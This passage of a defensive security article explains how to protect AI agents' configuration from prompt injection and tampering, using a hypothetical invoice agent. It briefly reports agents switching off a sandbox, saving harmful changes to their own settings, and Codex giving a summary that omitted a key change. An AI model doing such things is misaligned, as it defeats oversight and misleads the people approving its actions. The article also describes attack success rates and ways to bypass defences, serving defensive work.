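All of these methods train the agent to resist text from sources it shouldn't trust. GPT-Red, for example, could alter one tool result or a few ordinary files, but not a privileged file such as AGENTS.md. This restriction makes sense because an agent has to follow its owner's instructions, but a model can do very well against GPT-Red without learning to question a rule planted in its instruction file. Training a model to prioritize trusted instructions could even make it follow such a rule more reliably, though none of these studies tested that.

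Training doesn't protect an agent against some changes to its configuration. The agent's learned resistance to attacks is in its model's weights, so changing the model address to point to a different model removes that resistance. A raised approval limit also takes effect however well the model was trained.

The defences themselves can depend on settings. AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against the SRFT version of Qwen3-8B 1.1 percent of the time, but switching off the model's reasoning step raised that to 14.3 percent, almost the rate for the untrained model. Someone could switch off that step just to save money. In Google's calendar test, an attacker who deleted the warning from Gemini 2.5's prompt would have raised TAP's success rate from 6.2 to 94.6 percent.

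## How can an organisation protect its agents' configuration?

An organisation can protect its agents' configuration by controlling changes to it as strictly as changes to software that handles money. Only a few people may change it, someone else reviews each change, and the system loads only approved versions. Text from outsiders can still deceive the model, so the organisation also needs to limit what the agent can do and test it regularly. Official bodies recommend most of these measures, but their guidance offers little evidence of how well the measures work.

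### Controlling changes

The company should store the invoice agent's configuration separately from the data the agent works with. It could let the agent read the configuration but allow only the program that installs approved versions to change it. McKinsey kept Lilli's prompts in the same database as its users' chat messages. Separate storage wouldn't have kept CodeWall's agent away from the messages, but it would have prevented a command to that database from rewriting the prompts.

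A version history records who changed which line and when, and lets the company restore an earlier version. Signatures go further by preventing unapproved versions from loading:

1. An employee proposes a change, such as a new bookkeeping rule.
2. A second employee reads the change and approves it.
3. A program computes the file's hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file does. It signs the hash with a private key that neither the agent nor the first employee can use.
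4. Before each session, the scaffolding recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If the check fails, the agent doesn't start and someone receives an alert.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that organisations sign instructions, check the integrity of task definitions, and keep a way to return to a version known to work. Six security agencies from five countries, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the guidance.

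xAI already had a review process when someone changed Grok's prompt in May 2025, but that person got around it. If Grok had loaded only signed prompts, the person would also have needed the signing key. However, a signature shows who approved a file, not whether the file is safe. A reviewer could easily have signed the three harmless-looking lines behind Grok's offensive posts in July 2025. A version history might have helped xAI find those lines sooner.

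The agencies recommend checking authorisation at every request, not only at the start of a session. They describe a hypothetical support agent that checks permissions once, at start-up. When an attacker compromises one of its components, the agent keeps relying on the old decisions and gives the attacker access to customers' accounts.

Instruction files, including those that come with someone else's project, need the same review as the rest of the configuration. Loading CLAUDE.md from the project's approved version would have kept the attacker who targeted ambient-code from writing the reviewer's rules, regardless of what the model decided. A fixed list of folders from which an agent may load instructions would have stopped the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. NVIDIA's test library overwrote AGENTS.md while the library was running, so no reviewer would have seen the new text beforehand.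 A signature check would have caught the change, provided the library couldn't also alter the checking program.

The agent shouldn't be able to write its own settings. The agencies advise prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges, and want system designers or operators to decide which actions need approval. For the invoice agent, changing the approval limit should require a different login from the one that opens the payment queue. OpenClaw lacked this separation, so one stolen token gave access to both the agent and its protections. Locked settings would also have stopped Codex and Claude Code from saving the harmful changes in Forever's tests, and Cursor's agent from switching off its sandbox. But developers could no longer click "allow always" and have the agent save the permission.

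Passwords and access tokens should stay out of all these files. A separate program can issue a credential when a task needs one and let it expire soon afterwards. The settings files that developers accidentally published on npm would then have contained no credentials, or only expired ones. Aqua failed to replace every credential exposed in the first attack on Trivy, but short-lived credentials expire even if nobody replaces them.

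Alerts limit the damage when the other measures fail. In the earlier example, the agent followed a planted rule for 5 percent of invoices and misdirected an average of ten payments over five days. If someone responds to an alert and restores the file within an hour, the agent processes only about five invoices before the rule is removed, and the average falls to 0.25 payments. The alert should go to someone other than the person who made the change, and the agent should not be able to write to the log.

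The NCSC also recommends "honeytokens", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. For example, the company could leave a fake bank login next to the agent's settings. No employee has a reason to use it, so any attempt to log in with it reveals an intruder.

This scheme doesn't work for memory, because the agent writes to it during normal work and nobody can review every note. The company can record which email each note came from and delete old notes. It can also make sure important facts never come from memory. For example, the payment software could take bank account details only from the company's supplier register.

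### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

A forged invoice can deceive an agent whose configuration is intact. The six agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. This scenario closely resembles the invoice agent's situation.

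Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and argues that some systems should not use them if the remaining risk is too high. For the others, he passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. For example, an agent reading a supplier's invoice should not be able to read the finance mailbox, because the supplier can't.

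The table shows how the company could apply least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task requires.

| Part of the invoice agent | Access it needs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read the invoice folder | Searching or sending other finance mail |
| Order database | Look up one order by its number | Copying the whole database |
| Payment queue | Add payments to accounts in the supplier register | Paying an account named only in an invoice |
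| Bank login | Prepare payments but not release them | Bypassing the queue's approval step |
| Tool list | The three tools for these tasks | Running commands or installing packages |
| Network | The mailbox, database, payment system and model provider | Sending data to an unknown server |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't determine which actions the agent is allowed to take there. The bank may accept the invoice agent's login for any payment, so the company's own software has to check that each payment is part of the agent's task.

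Network restrictions also protect against a change to the model's address. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that in August 2026 the NCSC recommended blocking connections by default where possible and allowing only those the agent requires. If the invoice agent can reach only its approved model provider, changing the address to a fraudster's server just stops the agent from working. The agent must not be able to change the list of allowed connections. The restrictions won't stop an attacker from sending data through an allowed service, as the malicious Trivy add-on would have done by creating repositories in its victims' GitHub accounts.

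Human approval is the last check before money leaves the company, but the clerk sees only payments above $5,000. Ten forged invoices for $4,900 each could therefore cost the company $49,000 without any review. If software held any payment that would take the day's unreviewed total above $15,000, only three would go through. The fraudster could try again the next day, but the company would have had time to notice the fraud.

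A clerk who reviews a fraudulent payment may still approve it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes cases where an agent's confident, polished explanation misleads the person approving its action. In NVIDIA's test, Codex's summary omitted the one important change. The approval screen should therefore show facts from the payment software, such as whether the account is in the supplier register, instead of the agent's summary.

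Suppose a forged invoice deceives the agent 40 percent of the time and the clerk misses one in ten of the resulting payments. If the two errors were independent, 4 percent of forged invoices would succeed. The true figure is probably higher, because an invoice that convinces the agent may also convince the clerk.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simple test for when an agent needs supervision. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

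- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them. The rule draws on a similar one for the Chromium browser and on Willison's "lethal trifecta".

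The invoice agent has all three properties because it reads strangers' emails, searches the order database and prepares payments. The clerk supervises only payments above $5,000, so the agent breaks the rule for every smaller one. The company could fix this in several ways:

| Properties left | Change to the invoice agent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads invoices only from trusted suppliers | An intruder may control a supplier's mailbox |
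| A and C | It has no access to orders or private data | It can't match invoices to orders |
| A and B | A clerk approves every payment | The clerk has more work and may stop reading carefully |

The company could also keep small payments automatic if software reliably checked them, for instance by blocking payments to unregistered accounts. A clerk would then have to confirm each new account by calling a number already on file.

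An agent can sometimes change properties during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that first browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. Anything malicious it read is still in its context, but it can no longer send out what it finds in those systems.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover every danger. A user may confirm a warning without reading it, an agent may make its own mistakes, and an injection can still put false information into an answer. Some useful agents run in the background, where asking a person for confirmation is disruptive or ineffective. Meta presents the rule as an addition to least privilege and supports it with worked examples instead of measurements.

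The rule also depends on a trustworthy configuration. Even if an agent with properties B and C reads nothing from strangers, an attacker who plants a line in its instruction file can still misdirect its payments. A company that applies the rule should treat any file an outsider can change as untrustworthy input.

### Designs that don't rely on spotting attacks

David C wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that limits the agent's actions whatever the model decides. He warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection, and against filters that block known attack phrases, which an attacker can reword endlessly. He cites *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) as one of the first major publications on protection through design. The paper, from Google and the Swiss university ETH, presents a system called CaMeL.

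A design that follows David C's advice could process invoices like this:

1. The company fixes the steps before any invoice arrives: read the invoice, look up the order, compare the amounts and prepare a payment.
2. A model with no tools reads the invoice and returns only a supplier number, an order number and an amount.
3. Ordinary software checks that each value has the right format and looks up the order.
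4. If the amounts match and nobody has paid the order already, the software prepares a payment to the account in the supplier register.

A hidden instruction in the invoice can influence only the model in step 2. That model may return a wrong number, but it can't send email, choose a bank account or add a step. A trained attacker such as PISmith might succeed more often than a hand-written attack, but it couldn't do more damage. A fraudster who cites a genuine order for the right amount could trigger a payment, but the money would go to the real supplier.

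Fixed steps make the agent less flexible. If six of the day's 40 invoices contain something the steps don't cover, such as a request to split a bill between two orders, the clerk has to process 15 percent of invoices by hand. A design that stops every attack may therefore be a poor choice if it also stops too much genuine work. Before adopting a design, the company should measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with and without it, as well as how many attacks succeed.

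These designs still need a protected configuration. The steps, the format rules and the supplier register are all settings or stored data, and someone who can edit them can redirect payments without fooling a model.

### Testing with an attacker model

An organisation can use an attacker model to test its own agent. Unlike an outsider, the organisation already has the full configuration, can see every tool call, and doesn't need to hide failed attempts.

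The organisation should run the test on a replica of the agent with the same model version, prompt, tools and settings, but with a fake mailbox, invented suppliers and no real credentials. It should also contain the attacker model, because the NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape from a sandbox.

Each test needs a goal that software can verify:

| Attacker's goal | How the company checks |
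|---|---|
| Pay an account outside the supplier register | Inspect the test payment queue |
| Send finance mail to an outsider | Inspect the test outbox and network log |
| Change an instruction file or approval limit | Compare the files with the signed versions |
| Avoid the clerk | Look for several payments just below the limit |

The company should also include genuine invoices, since an agent that rejects everything would pass all four checks.

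A capable general-purpose model with written instructions is a reasonable first attacker, since GPT-5, without special training, did about as well as AutoInject on similar tasks. The company can give the model the system prompt and details of the defences, so that the results don't depend on keeping them secret. People should also attack the agent, because they have found attacks that automated searches missed.

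One failed attempt shows very little, because ruling out a success rate above 1 percent takes about 300 independent attempts that all fail. Attempts on the same invoice aren't independent, so the company should spread them across many invoices. Testing four goals on 25 invoices, with ten attempts at each combination, would take 1,000 runs. If each run cost 39 cents, as one of ambient-code's reviews did, running the agent would cost $390, plus the cost of the attacker model.

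The organisation should repeat the tests after every change to the configuration. Even a small change can have a large effect. For example, switching off Qwen3-8B's reasoning step removed most of its trained resistance to attacks. The organisation should also repeat the tests when the model version changes, even if the model's address stays the same. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing continually during development and varying the agent's tools, model and access to resources.

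The attacker model should search for new attacks each time the configuration changes, not just repeat old ones, because a new prompt may block those and introduce a different weakness. The search can be short for minor edits but should be full for new tools or higher limits. The company could sign a configuration only if it passes, so that an untested one can't load.

Some tests need no attacker model. An employee can change one character in the replica's instruction file, point the model address at another server, or use the agent's login to try to raise the approval limit. The company can then see whether the software blocks each change and how soon the alert arrives.

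### Official guidance

The NCSC has issued several pieces of advice since David C's article in December 2025. In May 2026, it published its own summary alongside the six agencies' guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists its main recommendations as least privilege, limited scope, temporary credentials and secure default settings. The NCSC added that an organisation shouldn't deploy an agent whose actions it can't understand, monitor or contain.

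The NCSC issued its August 2026 advice after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. It tells organisations to give each agent its own identity, name the people responsible for it and make sure they can halt it immediately. It also warns against relying only on the protections built into a model or agent framework. The advice is interim, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance.

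In November 2026, the NCSC issued advice on automated attack tools such as ARTEX, which criminals use to probe organisations cheaply. It says these tools mostly exploit leaked credentials, incorrect settings and other basic weaknesses. It recommends limiting the rate of requests and removing useful details from error messages, among other measures. Both steps would have hindered CodeWall's agent, which used Lilli's error messages to refine its queries.

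OWASP published its list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. They include goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, and poisoned memory or context. None of the names mentions configuration directly, so a company using the list has to look for configuration tampering under several headings. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights OWASP's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as it needs for safe, limited tasks. Least privilege restricts which systems the invoice agent can reach, while least agency also restricts what it may decide there without asking.

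NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST has published a concept paper and a proposed plan covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents. A concept paper is an early step, and in 2026 NIST was still asking the public for information about securing agents.

The six agencies give the most cautious advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. On a strict reading, the invoice agent shouldn't have a bank login. The company could instead let the agent compare invoices with orders and have a clerk enter every payment.

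Most of this guidance is based on experience with other software and on reasoning about how agents fail. The agencies report no tests of the measures they recommend, and they say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Real attacks on ambient-code and Datadog provide some evidence for limiting permissions, because limited permissions reduced the possible damage.

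Signatures and locked settings need less testing against attacker models because they don't depend on a model's judgement. A company can check that they work by trying to change a file. It is harder to know how much they reduce the overall risk, because nobody has good figures on how often attackers target an agent's configuration instead of sending it a deceptive message.
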